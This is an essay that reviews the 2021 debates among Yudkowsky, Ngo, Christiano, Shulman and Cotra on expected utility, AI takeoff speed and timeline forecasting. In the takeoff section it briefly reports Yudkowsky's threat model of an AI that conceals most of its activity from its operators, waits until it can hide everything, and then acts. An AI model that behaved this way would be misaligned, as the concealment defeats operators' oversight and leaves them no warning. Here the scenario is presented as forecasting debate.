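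Yudkowsky replied that he already allowed for surprises when he told people to prepare for a "miracle". Ngo had taken the word to mean something with negligible probability and hadn't realised that Yudkowsky meant it as practical advice. When Ngo pressed him for a number, Yudkowsky put the chance that a miracle would save humanity below 10%, largely because he thought people were too unprepared to take advantage of one.

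Yudkowsky also had a good reason not to take comfort in the prospect of surprises. He compared expecting a revolution to bring one particular benefit to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball came up 37. If only a few narrow paths lead to safety, an unknown disturbance probably won't push the world onto one of them. But Ngo doubted that the paths were so narrow. Yudkowsky inferred their narrowness from his ideas about consequentialism, so using it to defend his confidence in those ideas would be circular.

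Yudkowsky's other defence was that Ngo had misread him. He said he had always presented self-improvement as a way for an already advanced AGI to become much more capable, never as the way AI would reach human generality. This is hard to reconcile with his remark elsewhere that AI might get somewhat past human level without "the old tricks that I thought would be necessary".

Yudkowsky blamed the original mistake partly on his audience. So many people had agreed with Hanson that Yudkowsky worried about how Hanson might be right and how to persuade them, and didn't think enough about how reality might differ from his own beliefs in either direction. By 2021 much of his audience had learned the subject from him, which can also distort what a person pays attention to.

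### Expected utility and the money pump

Ngo also wanted to know what Yudkowsky meant by a utility function, a term from *expected utility theory*. In that theory, an agent's utility function gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, that measures how much the agent wants it. To judge an action, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose wheat is worth 10 to a farmer in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, while millet is worth 6 in either. If she thinks a wet year is 70% likely, the expected utility of wheat is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, which is more than 6, so she should plant wheat. If she thinks a wet year is only 40% likely, wheat's expected utility falls to 5.2 and she should plant millet.

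One argument for choosing like this is that people who don't can lose money and get nothing in return. Ann prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and she will pay a dollar for any swap she prefers. If she has an apple, a trader can charge her a dollar to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for the original apple. She then has the same apple and three dollars less, and the trader can repeat this cycle, which is called a *money pump*.

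Inconsistent probabilities can get people into the same trouble. Ben will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If he buys both, he spends $1.20 and gets back a dollar whatever the weather. He can avoid this only if his two probabilities add up to 100%. Yudkowsky concluded that a mind has to put weights on possible futures or it will lose money through trades like these. He thought it could do this without explicit arithmetic, and he saw expected utility at work wherever something weighs different courses of events in deciding what to do.

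The argument depends on knowing what the agent wants. If Ann enjoys swapping fruit, she has spent three dollars on something she enjoys, and nobody has cheated her. Ngo raised a more serious case, an agent that turns down money because of its honour. Yudkowsky replied that either an observer might see how honour helps the agent reach its goals, or selection for other outcomes wouldn't produce honour. Ngo pointed out that evolution had given people an instinct not to kill, which they don't experience as a means to anything. Yudkowsky said this was because people don't fully understand their own consequentialism. He also doubted that the instinct was universal, recalling that 40% of deaths among Yanomami men came from fights within the tribe.

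It is hard to see what behaviour would count against a theory applied this way. If an action looks purposeful, it supports the theory, and if it doesn't, the purpose may be hidden from the person acting. Ngo had tried to make this more precise by asking what a utility function is defined over, for example in a human. Yudkowsky's most definite answer was "paths through time". But if an agent can have any preferences about whole courses of events, then everything it does maximises some utility function. The money pump shows how an agent can waste resources, given its goals, but it takes a further argument to show that an AI trained on hard problems will have large goals in the outside world.

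### Ngo's request for advance predictions

Ngo asked how strongly successful predictions in economics supported expected utility theory, or whether the theory had succeeded in other fields. He wanted *advance predictions*, which someone derives from a theory and states before knowing the outcome. Yudkowsky said the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because evolution had trained "protein blobs" to run around the savanna and they had also gone to the moon. Ngo repeated that he was asking for successful predictions, not for evidence in general.

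Yudkowsky admitted that the theory had made few new predictions, because common sense had already supplied most of what it predicts. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. A sceptic who first takes this to mean dressing up for dates, and then learns that it means orgasms, complains that everybody knew that already. Yudkowsky thought the sceptic was overlooking real evidence, since organisms could just as easily have wanted to roll down hills. He said that expected utility theory similarly predicts that people want some things more than others, and that someone who wants money will look for a way round a regulation that stops them making it.

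Ngo agreed that fitting known facts was important evidence. But people had also used evolutionary theory to make new predictions, and he found it strange that a theory could support such strong claims about things nobody can check yet without helping to predict anything they can check. He pointed out that very clever people had badly overestimated how well an elegant theory fitted the data they already had, and said advance predictions were almost the only reliable protection he knew of against this mistake. Yudkowsky objected that theories don't all predict the past equally well if people derive the predictions correctly. Ngo answered that they were disputing whether Yudkowsky had derived his correctly.

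Yudkowsky didn't have a good reply to this. Nobody disputes that people weigh outcomes and likelihoods, but Yudkowsky forecast that training will produce an AI that weighs them to pursue an alien goal and kills everyone. Getting from the first claim to the second takes several steps at which a person could go wrong without noticing. A few successful predictions would have shown that he could reason through such steps reliably.

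But Ngo hadn't said what would count as a success. Yudkowsky asked him what a theory this simple could predict that no other theory could. Ngo answered only that deep theories tend to shed light in unexpected places, and that he wasn't sure whether this one was deep. Yudkowsky then asked whether numbers, addition and probability were deep theories. Ngo thought all three had led to successful new predictions, and for probability he cited applications of the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky said that in that case he could claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success, such as those for deciding when to stop searching and take the best offer so far, though this seemed to him too easy a way to win. Ngo thought these examples were better than nothing but reflected only shallow properties of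 the theory.

Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange. Newton's theory of gravity led astronomers to Neptune. As one comment on the debate points out, it is a mistake to demand a similar success from probability theory. But arithmetic alone can't predict next year's price of bread, and the more expected utility theory resembles arithmetic, the more Yudkowsky's forecast has to depend on other assumptions, such as how training shapes an AI's goals. Those assumptions are empirical claims, so it is fair to ask what they have predicted.

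Yudkowsky also argued that people had only two major examples of general optimisers to learn from, natural selection and human beings. He said the alternative to reasoning from those as well as possible was to profess modesty while relying on unstated theories. Ngo thought this shortage of examples made it worse that nobody had used the theory to predict anything about either one. Yudkowsky replied that he would love to have detailed predictions confirmed by experiment, but compared this to wanting ten billion dollars.

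Yudkowsky then accused Ngo of wanting a "public obeisance" that he considered a wasted motion. He said that when he was lost in a forest, he tried to work out which way was north rather than announcing that he needed an experimentally tested theory of forests. He accepted that it would be an error to walk as confidently as if he had a map, and he pointed to his habit of adding that the future is hard to predict. One reader's summary, posted under the EA Forum copy of Ngo and Yudkowsky, puts this defence more clearly than he did, saying that everyday successes were good enough because Yudkowsky wasn't claiming the confidence of a law of physics.

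Ngo replied that he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky did, so any weakness in the theory that they were lost was relevant. Yudkowsky responded by talking about disclaimers. But Ngo was asking how sure he was, which is a fair question even for someone still trying to work out which way is north. Yudkowsky said he had adjusted his confidence, but he didn't explain how far, or why he was still so pessimistic afterward.

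Soares said the discussion seemed to be going in a circle. He thought they might have found a deeper crux about what conclusions a person may draw from what observations. This could explain why Yudkowsky's probabilities were so concentrated and Ngo's weren't. He suggested that each man paraphrase the other. Yudkowsky said he would have trouble because he found "epistemic helplessness" painful to type out, though Ngo had told him a few minutes earlier that he wasn't advocating helplessness.

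Ngo also left points unanswered. Before the break he had mentioned specific ideas about how the consequentialism argument might fail in practice, and Soares had put them on the agenda, but the participants argued about predictions and then governments, and nobody returned to those ideas. Near the end, Ngo asked for Yudkowsky's biggest disagreement with "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano's essay arguing for gradual progress. Yudkowsky wondered whether Ngo had thought to ask what detailed predictions the essay's theories had made. He said that much of the essay explained why nobody should expect those theories to fit even the known history of human evolution. He suspected that people made this kind of complaint about predictions very selectively. This was a fair challenge, and Ngo's closing remarks didn't address it.

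When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed on 4 October, with Soares moderating, Ngo began by asking how strongly GPT-3 supported Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky conceded that it was some evidence for Amodei's view, which seemed close to Christiano's.

Ngo's second question was how they should proceed, given that Yudkowsky thought it would be wrong to explain directly what he believed separated humans from chimpanzees. Humans were one of the two examples Yudkowsky had said everyone must rely on. Ngo had already written down his own explanation of the difference. He argued that culture accumulates only if each generation copies the last one accurately enough, so chimpanzees had little culture to build on and evolution wasn't selecting them for developing technology. Because Yudkowsky withheld his explanation, other people couldn't check it for mistakes as they could Ngo's.

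### Readers' attempts to supply a prediction

Some readers on LessWrong tried to supply what Ngo had asked for. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, offered a prediction about bacteria and said he had seen no experiments testing it. A bacterium can often turn substance A into B and B back into A, because it sometimes has too much of one and sometimes too much of the other. Doing both at once would waste energy. Wentworth predicted that at any given time one can assign a value to every substance in the cell, including those that carry energy, such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more in total than its products.

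Suppose A is worth 3, the energy carrier 2 and B 6. Turning A and one energy carrier into B raises the total from 5 to 6, so the cell allows it. Turning B back into A lowers the total from 6 to 3, so the cell blocks it. A cell that ran both reactions would end up where it began, like Ann, but would lose energy instead of dollars. He expected the value of reserves like fat to be a weighted average of their worth in the environments the organism might meet next, which brings in probability as well.

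Wentworth expected exceptions, such as cells that burn energy to hold a chemical signal steady or to react quickly. If the prediction failed, he thought biologists would probably discover that the cell was doing something useful they hadn't understood. Adam Shimi objected that this sounded as if a false prediction wouldn't count against the theory. Wentworth replied that his fallback was also a prediction, because if biologists investigated the anomaly and found nothing new going on, that would count very heavily against expected utility theory.

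This answer is better than any Yudkowsky gave because it gives the theory a prediction that a laboratory could test. But even if the prediction turned out true, it would show only that natural selection removes a certain kind of waste from cells, and a bacterium can use its chemicals efficiently without having any plans for the world.

Other readers defended Yudkowsky's confidence by comparing his theory to thermodynamics. Vaniver said that if someone showed him an engine that seemed to beat the theoretical limit on efficiency, he would look for a hidden energy source before doubting thermodynamics. A commenter called dxu argued that once people see how the conservation of energy follows from deeper features of physics, they can no longer imagine a world otherwise like ours without it, so critics should have to name a specific difference between AGI and the systems Yudkowsky's theory already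 covers. One reply was that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because anyone who accepted the argument would also have to believe in deep theories linking AGI with capitalism, or intelligence with ethics. That reply seems right, because physicists can check each step from the symmetries of physical laws to the conservation of energy, while Yudkowsky had not published a comparable derivation showing that AI would be lethal.

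### The homework remark and the warning about ad hominem

When Ngo first asked what a utility function is defined over, Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know how to prescribe the homework exercises, but he suggested one possible kind. Ngo could take agents whose choices supposedly broke the theory and work out how to pump money from them, a few dozen times. Yudkowsky said that if someone told him this, he would see which way the homework was going to change his mind and save time by changing it immediately. He found this ability "dramatically missing from many non-Eliezers".

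As with the Deep Stuff, Ngo couldn't foresee what he would learn, so changing his mind early would have been deference. Yudkowsky wondered aloud whether the remark was helpful. Ngo ignored it and asked his question about honour, and Yudkowsky told him more in reply than he would have if Ngo had changed his mind when asked.

Wentworth believed that some theories have a recognisable pattern that lets them cover many new cases. He said he relied on it heavily and that many people had never noticed it. He too apologised for not knowing a quick way to make it visible, and acknowledged that this was extremely frustrating to hear repeatedly. But he pointed to exercises he had written, and recommended taking physics and economics classes and looking for uses of their ideas that didn't resemble the familiar ones. Someone who doubts the pattern could at least try that and report back.

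Some of Yudkowsky's other remarks were about his critics themselves. He thought the typical effective altruist had no experience of using a simple generalisation that reaches far beyond the obvious cases. When the dispute about predictions ended, he said that most effective altruists "suck at explicit epistemology", meaning they are bad at reasoning about how to reason, and that those at Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute were not much of an exception. Half an hour later, Ngo asked him to name the most impressive technology that would reach the market before AGI killed everyone. Yudkowsky said that if he really had to predict this, he would probably consult the writer Gwern and Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute.

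Even if the verdict was accurate, it had no bearing on whether Ngo's request was reasonable, since someone who is bad at epistemology can still ask a good question. Shimi thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood the question. Ngo seemed to be asking why others should take Yudkowsky's word for it, which can sound like a challenge to Yudkowsky's status. Shimi thought Ngo was instead asking which of Yudkowsky's ways of thinking were supposed to be good at finding the truth.

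The discussion got sharper when it turned to governments, from which Yudkowsky expected very little. Ngo suggested that one could also conclude from Covid that governments will restrict new technologies at enormous cost to avoid a small risk of great harm. Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic and not sane. Soares told him to be careful about attacking Ngo instead of his argument, and said Ngo might not be doing the insane thing Yudkowsky imagined. Ngo explained that he wasn't predicting such restrictions and only wanted to show that Yudkowsky was choosing pessimistic interpretations. Yudkowsky then argued that a government so cautious about new technology would have banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

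After publication, Yudkowsky praised Ngo's patience in the comments and called him in many ways an innocent bystander to remarks aimed mainly at other people. Ngo said it wasn't a problem and that he shared many of the frustrations. He now thought he understood consequentialism well enough to come up with an analogy about as good as Soares's laser one, but he still didn't know why Yudkowsky found the idea so much more compelling than he did. Perhaps Yudkowsky understood its details and implications better, or they had different intuitions about how far to trust a high-level abstraction.

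## Paul Christiano on how suddenly advanced AI will arrive

Ngo had asked Yudkowsky what he disagreed with most in Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". That afternoon, 14 September, Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section and typed his reactions into the channel. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) contains more than four hours of his commentary, followed by a live argument between the two that began at 22:15 and ran past midnight. They resumed on 20 and 21 September (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky), and Carl Shulman then argued much of Christiano's side (Shulman and Yudkowsky).

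They were arguing about *takeoff*, the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to overwhelming. Ngo hoped this period would be long and eventful enough for people to practise on weaker systems and for governments to react. If it lasted a weekend, people would get only one serious attempt at alignment.

### The four-year doubling

Christiano claimed that world output, the total value of what everyone produces in a year, will double over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output has to grow about 19% a year to double in four years, and 100% to double in one. In 2021 he put actual growth at 3 to 4% a year. At 3%, output takes more than 23 years to double.

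Suppose output grows by 10% one year and by 15%, 22% and 33% in the next three. It has then doubled in four years, and if growth keeps rising until it reaches 100% a year, Christiano is right. If growth instead stays at 4% until output doubles in a single year, he is wrong, because four years at 4% add only 17%.

Christiano, like Yudkowsky, expected AI progress to become explosive, but he thought people would see it coming. He called this "slow" takeoff, though it is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's version. The world economy would double in four years, which now takes 23, and Christiano said most people would call that the end times. He expected the output of AI systems to double about once a year until AI took over the work of improving AI, and then to double in six months, three months and so on.

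Christiano's essay said that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big effects later, counting from 2021. Christiano was counting back from the arrival of superintelligence. If it arrives in 2040 either way, a gradual takeoff does mean more upheaval in 2035. But people who disagree about the speed of takeoff tend to disagree about its date as well.

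Yudkowsky also said that Christiano had misdescribed the opposing view as growth leaping from 3% to 3,000% a year. He thought it most likely that growth would stay around 5% until everyone fell over dead within seconds. He was happy to argue against the four-year doubling if an AI consuming the solar system counted as the one-year doubling. This gave them a shared test, although nobody would survive to see the result if Yudkowsky was right.

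### Why Christiano expected warning

Christiano first argued that if someone can raise enough money to train an AGI that could take over the world, someone else could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained one that merely transforms the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. As AI becomes more valuable, more people invest in it and use up the easy improvements. He guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and expected spending to reach trillions before advanced AI arrives. A small team can leap ahead in a neglected field but would struggle to do so in an industry that has already spent trillions.

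His second reason was that progress would not suddenly speed up when AI overtook people at improving AI. Suppose people can double the ability of AI systems every year. An AI working alone might at first need sixteen years to do the same, then a year later its successor needs eight, and the next one four. People remain faster until an AI needs only about a year, so progress is still about as fast as before when AI overtakes them. Christiano asked why an AI would instead overtake people when it could double its ability in ten seconds. An AI that could do that would have had slower predecessors, and one of those would have overtaken people first.

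This argument assumes that the time an AI takes to improve itself falls smoothly, but it assumes nothing about GDP or wise investors. Christiano guessed that this time halves every year. Yudkowsky doubted that there was any such number to plot. He asked when exactly in prehistory human intelligence had been as fast as evolution, and what anyone would put on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. He didn't think GPT-3 would ever improve itself into a superintelligence, however long it ran, and Christiano agreed. Ajeya Cotra suggested that in both their views, the time an AI needs to become a superintelligence this way starts out infinite. Yudkowsky expected it to drop straight to something short, while Christiano expected it to drop to something long and then shrink. Christiano said this was probably their main disagreement.

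### How Yudkowsky thought a jump could happen

Yudkowsky accepted that powerful AI would have precursors. He said that Chicago had an almost critical nuclear pile about an hour before it had the first critical one. But he denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have close to 95% of the effect, or must come years earlier.

In a nuclear pile, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, fewer than one neutron in 20,000 is left after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, the number of neutrons grows more than 20,000 times over the same period. Adding uranium a little at a time changes the factor smoothly, but the pile's behavior changes suddenly when the factor passes 1. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement could have a similar threshold, and that the essay was wrong to infer smooth results from smooth changes in design.

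He described other ways the effect could lag behind the technology. Nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Similarly, he argued, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators will wait, because it would be caught if it acted, while one that can hide everything will act. The two AIs have similar abilities, but the operators see nothing from the first that would warn them about the second.

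The next day Yudkowsky described what he took to be the essay's central assumption, that there are no important secrets about how to build AGI. He meant secrets in the investor Peter Thiel's sense, things that are knowable but not yet widely known, which Thiel argues innovators depend on. In Christiano's forecast, as Yudkowsky read it, nobody can spend a billion dollars on the real path to AGI before anyone else has spent a hundred million on it, because all the serious investors already know which path it is. Yudkowsky had written fiction set in a world that competent, called dath ilan, where factories for mRNA vaccines would have been ready before Covid. He was willing to discuss the possibility that AI would turn out that way but refused to assume it.

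He also asked how readers would react to a mirror-image essay that assumed fast takeoff and then showed that each argument for slow takeoff might fail. This is a good criticism, because showing that no argument for a jump is conclusive doesn't make a smooth takeoff likely unless there was already good reason to expect one. But Christiano's point about overtaking is such a reason, and the comparison to a nuclear pile doesn't rebut it without some explanation of why self-improving AI would also have a threshold.

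### Whether the economy would let AI in

Some of the disagreement was about law. Yudkowsky thought governments had built an economy in which small amounts of cleverness could have little effect. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the wait was for permission to sell it. Similarly, better houses would be no use where building them was illegal. He expected regulation to keep AI's effects on economic output small until an AI was powerful enough to ignore the rules.

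Christiano replied that he expected the early growth to come from factories, robots, solar panels, mining equipment and above all computers, rather than from housing or medicine. He found it improbable that every country would refuse to build these things. Shulman went through the American economy sector by sector. Manufacturing was worth trillions of dollars, and the law already allowed robotic factories. Warehouses, farm machinery, finance and sales were also fairly open to AI, and almost nobody regulated how companies develop software. Even in medicine, a licensed doctor could follow the AI's advice.

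Yudkowsky said the same style of reasoning would have wrongly predicted in early 2020 that some countries would build vaccine factories well ahead of American approval and sell to whoever would pay. Shulman answered that pharmaceuticals were in the most heavily regulated tenth of industries. He admitted losing a bet at even odds on how well the United States would control the pandemic, but he had correctly bet that it would approve and deploy vaccines with unprecedented speed.

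Yudkowsky thought Shulman's survey listed optimistic considerations without saying how much to allow for disaster. Shulman replied that historical GDP and AI progress already reflect a normal rate of insanity and blunders, so extrapolating from them allows for it. That works for trends in AI, but it is less convincing for GDP, because growth of 19% a year would be a sharp break from the trend. Yudkowsky pointed out that he was the one predicting business as usual for GDP. Shulman thought AI would be powerful enough to break the trend even after a typical discount for human stupidity.

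Shulman's view of what came next was close to Yudkowsky's. He expected broadly human-level AGI to lead to an intelligence explosion or the end of the world in less than a year, but he thought AI would produce a lot of economic value first.

The output test therefore depends on the law as well as on how gradually AI improves. AI could improve gradually and still fail to double world output in four years because the law kept it out of the economy. Christiano saw this by the end of the first night. He said his main update was that Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a hugely profitable AI, even if someone could do so with one that ended the world. This made Yudkowsky's theory harder to test, because profits were the easiest sign of an important AI to agree on.

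### Go and chess

Yudkowsky's favourite recent example of a jump was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. He said Go programs had improved by about one stone (the unit players use for handicaps) a year since 1980, and by 2012 the best ones played at the level of strong amateurs. About four years later, the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, was four or five stones stronger, which is close to the trend (Christiano and colleagues).

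AlphaZero, a later DeepMind system, was harder for Christiano to explain. He first estimated that it was about five years ahead of schedule. Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a measure and suggested Elo, the rating system used in chess, so Christiano recalculated. He assumed earlier progress of 200 Elo points a year and put AlphaZero about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is sixteen years of progress in five, or eleven years ahead of schedule. After allowing for extra hardware and a measurement method that made AlphaZero look stronger, he settled on ten years and agreed that this was much more than his first estimate.

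Christiano still thought AlphaGo fitted his theory, because very few people had been trying to improve Go programs before DeepMind spent so much on it. He expected jumps in neglected fields, but he didn't expect AGI to be neglected. Yudkowsky suspected hindsight. He said people can always find some line through the past that makes an event look predictable, and asked whether Christiano was on record before the match saying that AlphaGo would win because it was on trend. Christiano said he would have to search his old comments.

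However, Shulman had bet on AlphaGo to beat Lee, largely because of the earlier trend and DeepMind's spending. Yudkowsky remembered expert forecasters giving AlphaGo a 20% chance. That seems to be a mistake, since forecasts on Good Judgment Open and Metaculus were both at about 65% just before the match. Yudkowsky said that most of his surprise had come from the earlier win over Fan Hui, and he has a better case there. In 2014 Bostrom had extended the existing rate of progress and suggested that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade, but DeepMind did it in two years.

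Chess has much better records, but they didn't help either side much. Yudkowsky guessed that a graph of chess programs' strength would rise a little at Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, level off, and then jump with DeepMind's systems. He said he had no strong opinion about it. Christiano posted a list of the best programs' ratings by year but wasn't sure it covered recent enough years to show the effect of neural networks.

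### Transformers and GPT-3

In response to the essay's request for historical examples of a "secret sauce", a single insight that makes a technology work, Yudkowsky offered the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models. Christiano thought the transformer was a modest improvement. He said that the LSTM, the older design it replaced, lagged by only a factor of about three at predicting text when given ongoing small fixes, and he expected careful tuning to narrow the gap.

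Yudkowsky said it would favour his view if GPT-style systems stalled until someone found a new design. But he wouldn't say which innovations he would count as new designs, because he didn't want to help anyone find one. His secrecy, as with his account of what separates humans from chimpanzees, left Christiano with nothing definite to argue against.

In the comments on Yudkowsky and Christiano's discussion, Matthew Barnett plotted language models' scores on a standard test of how well they predict text, and found GPT-3 only a year or two ahead of the existing trend. Gwern replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with that score. He said people were surprised by its ability to pick up new tasks from a few examples, and asked who had used the trend to predict when that ability would appear. Yudkowsky agreed with Gwern and compared gradualists' defence to a shell game, in which they respond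 to a jump in what AI can do by pointing to something else that rose smoothly.

Christiano said he was also happy to predict revenue, jobs or scores on practical tasks. Forecasters extrapolate those, so Barnett had made the gradualist case look weaker than it was. But Gwern's point matters whoever is right about takeoff, because a smooth graph of prediction error gives little warning of a dangerous ability if nobody knows at what level of error that ability will appear.

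The growth of the GPT models also supported Christiano's side. Cotra reminded Yudkowsky that Christiano and Dario Amodei had expected bigger language models to work, and that before GPT-3 came out, researchers had published the scaling laws, formulas for how performance improves with size and computing power. In his conversation with Shulman, Yudkowsky accepted GPT-3 as "noticeable evidence" for Christiano's and Amodei's views, but warned that someone who keeps betting on a trend wins a little each time and loses much more when it breaks. Shulman said the laws had held while computing power grew by eight or nine factors of ten, which made him confident about the next couple but not about another ten.

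### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky cared most about an example from evolution. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but nowhere near 10% of the effect on the world. Christiano had already answered this in his essay. Evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving as chimpanzees, not for being useful, so it should not be surprising that usefulness appeared suddenly once selection happened to favour it. Engineers, he argued, will be trying to make AI useful all along, and things people try to improve tend to improve steadily.

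Yudkowsky thought this missed what the example shows about minds. He argued that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change to an ape had produced ability in many subjects at once, and an AI developer could come across a change like that.

A week later they argued about what the change had been. Christiano thought it was mostly more neurons, plus modest adaptations for culture. He estimated that extending the relationship between brain size and intelligence among humans down to a chimpanzee's brain size gives an IQ of about 40, which seemed to him roughly comparable to a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky objected that most people with an IQ of 40 have damaged brains rather than small ones. He also asked why, if size was what mattered, elephants or large dinosaurs hadn't developed human-level intelligence first, since a big brain would have been relatively easy for such large animals to support.

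Shulman had looked into the same question years before because it had bothered him too. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, but 98% of them are in the cerebellum, apparently to control the trunk. The human cortex has three times as many neurons as an elephant's, in half the mass. An animal without hands also gains less from being clever. Primates pack neurons better than most mammals. For ten times as many neurons, a rodent lineage needs about forty times the brain mass and a primate lineage only about thirteen. Shulman leaned towards explaining intelligence by size and experience but said the biology didn't cleanly establish it.

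His figures suggest that the crucial improvement came long before humans split from chimpanzees, and Yudkowsky agreed with much of that. He said his theory didn't require a major new algorithm between the two species, but he felt sure that something in the primate line had made bigger brains more useful than they were for dinosaurs.

This weakened the example as an argument for a future jump. The next morning, Cotra asked why Yudkowsky expected another key innovation in AI. She suggested that if evolution found its key innovation early and then spent millions of years scaling it up, the counterpart in AI could be the invention of neural networks decades ago. Yudkowsky replied to some of her other questions but not to this one. Rohin Shah had just posted a summary in which Yudkowsky's side believed in a single ability that goes from absent to human level with nothing in between, while Christiano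 believed in more and more general rules of thumb. But Shah placed Yudkowsky's transition between chimpanzees and humans, so even a careful reader could miss how much Yudkowsky had moved it.

### Inventions and industries

Christiano expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, trains, solar panels "or basically anything else", while Yudkowsky seemed to him to expect something like nuclear weapons. Even the bomb was less sudden than the AGI Yudkowsky expected, since the Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. Shulman cited a large survey by the research group AI Impacts that looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology and found nuclear weapons to be an extreme case.

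Yudkowsky said he could as easily point to the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Christiano replied that the first aeroplane had to get much better before it mattered, which was why so few people were working on aeroplanes. He argued that as an invention becomes important, it attracts an industry, and industries improve things in small steps. Yudkowsky answered that he was thinking of something that could bypass the economy altogether. He expected AGI to be unlike earlier technologies, and said he would worry about it far less if it were just like coal or nuclear weapons.

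From 23 September to 2 October, a larger group discussed general rules for forecasting technology. The most defensible gradualist rule is that a measure tends to rise steadily once many people are working hard to raise it. Yudkowsky could accept this and still expect a jump, because he doubted that people would be working on the right thing. He said that companies were spending billions on better software when AlphaGo appeared, but no other well-funded team of fifteen was building a system like it. He and the gradualists therefore disagree about whether the project that matters will be in an area where much of the AI industry is already working or in one that few others are pursuing.

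### A critic with a theory of his own

Ngo had mostly asked questions, but Christiano came with his own forecast and years of work on the subject. In his first message, he wrote that if Yudkowsky's views had predicted anything about 2015 to 2020, they had been much more wrong than right. Later he called Yudkowsky's models of a sudden threshold "bonkers". Yudkowsky said that Christiano thought in a different language and, instead of prescribing homework as he had before, kept asking what would count as evidence for each side.

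Yudkowsky was much harsher about the essay's readers. He wrote that anyone taken in by it was the sort of person who had believed Hanson in 2008 and then been "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo and GPT-3. He said he had no way to teach people to stop falling for such essays, and admitted that he no longer had the energy for calm arguments.

Scott Alexander's review of the takeoff debate also presents it as a sequel to Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson, with Christiano taking over the gradual side. The comparison is a helpful introduction, but it can make Yudkowsky's record look better than it is. GPT-3 was evidence against Hanson's view but for Christiano's, so the fact that Yudkowsky did better than Hanson wasn't evidence that he would do better than Christiano.

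Christiano objected most to this use of the past. He argued that Yudkowsky should be able to name some things in advance that their two theories predict differently. He was content if there were none until just before the end, but then neither theory could have a better record, and Yudkowsky shouldn't claim credit for great predictions. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know much about the period before the end, and that something somewhere would break upwards, though he couldn't say what. That position is coherent, but someone who holds it can't also treat each surprise as a point in his favour. They spent much of the following week looking for something to bet on.

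In the comments on the published conversation, Christiano wrote that he found this kind of "bluster" frustrating and condescending. Yudkowsky acknowledged the frustration and said Christiano was in a different and more clueful class than the early effective altruists who had nodded along with Hanson. Christiano apologised for his own tone, and later said he had been wrong to claim the epistemic high ground.

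After Shulman had repeatedly backed Christiano, Yudkowsky reasonably asked how independently Shulman, Christiano and Open Philanthropy had reached these opinions. Cotra joked that Shulman was "the source of all opinions" there. Shulman said he had worked out the evolutionary argument himself, and that Christiano had heard it from him but had also found parts of it independently. He had formed his views on the economy himself. He had already believed that technology rarely jumps, and the AI Impacts survey had made him surer. So the gradualists' opinions were only partly independent, and the same question applies to Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI.

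## Ajeya Cotra's forecast of AI timelines and Yudkowsky's attack on it

In 2020, a year before she joined Christiano's argument with Yudkowsky, Cotra shared a draft forecast of when advanced AI would arrive. She asked for comments in *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that her numbers were still "very much in flux". Holden Karnofsky relied on it anyway, and in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for general readers, he called it the forecast he found most informative. Open Philanthropy described the report as informal, but Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* that it was 169 pages long and likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. Yudkowsky thought the method behind the forecast was worthless.

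### How the forecast works

Cotra wanted to know when someone could afford to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, she first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, and then how soon a project could pay for it. She measured computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP.

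Nobody had trained a transformative AI, so Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. Because the answer depends on what counts as training a brain, she used several *biological anchors*, each a different way to compare training an AI with producing a brain, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

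| Anchor | What Cotra compared the training with | Central estimate in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person's brain activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-like network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-like network with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
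| Neural network, long horizon | The same network with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She assigned the last 10% to the possibility that all these estimates were much too low. The evolution anchor is ten trillion times as large as the lifetime anchor, so the forecast depends heavily on the weights.

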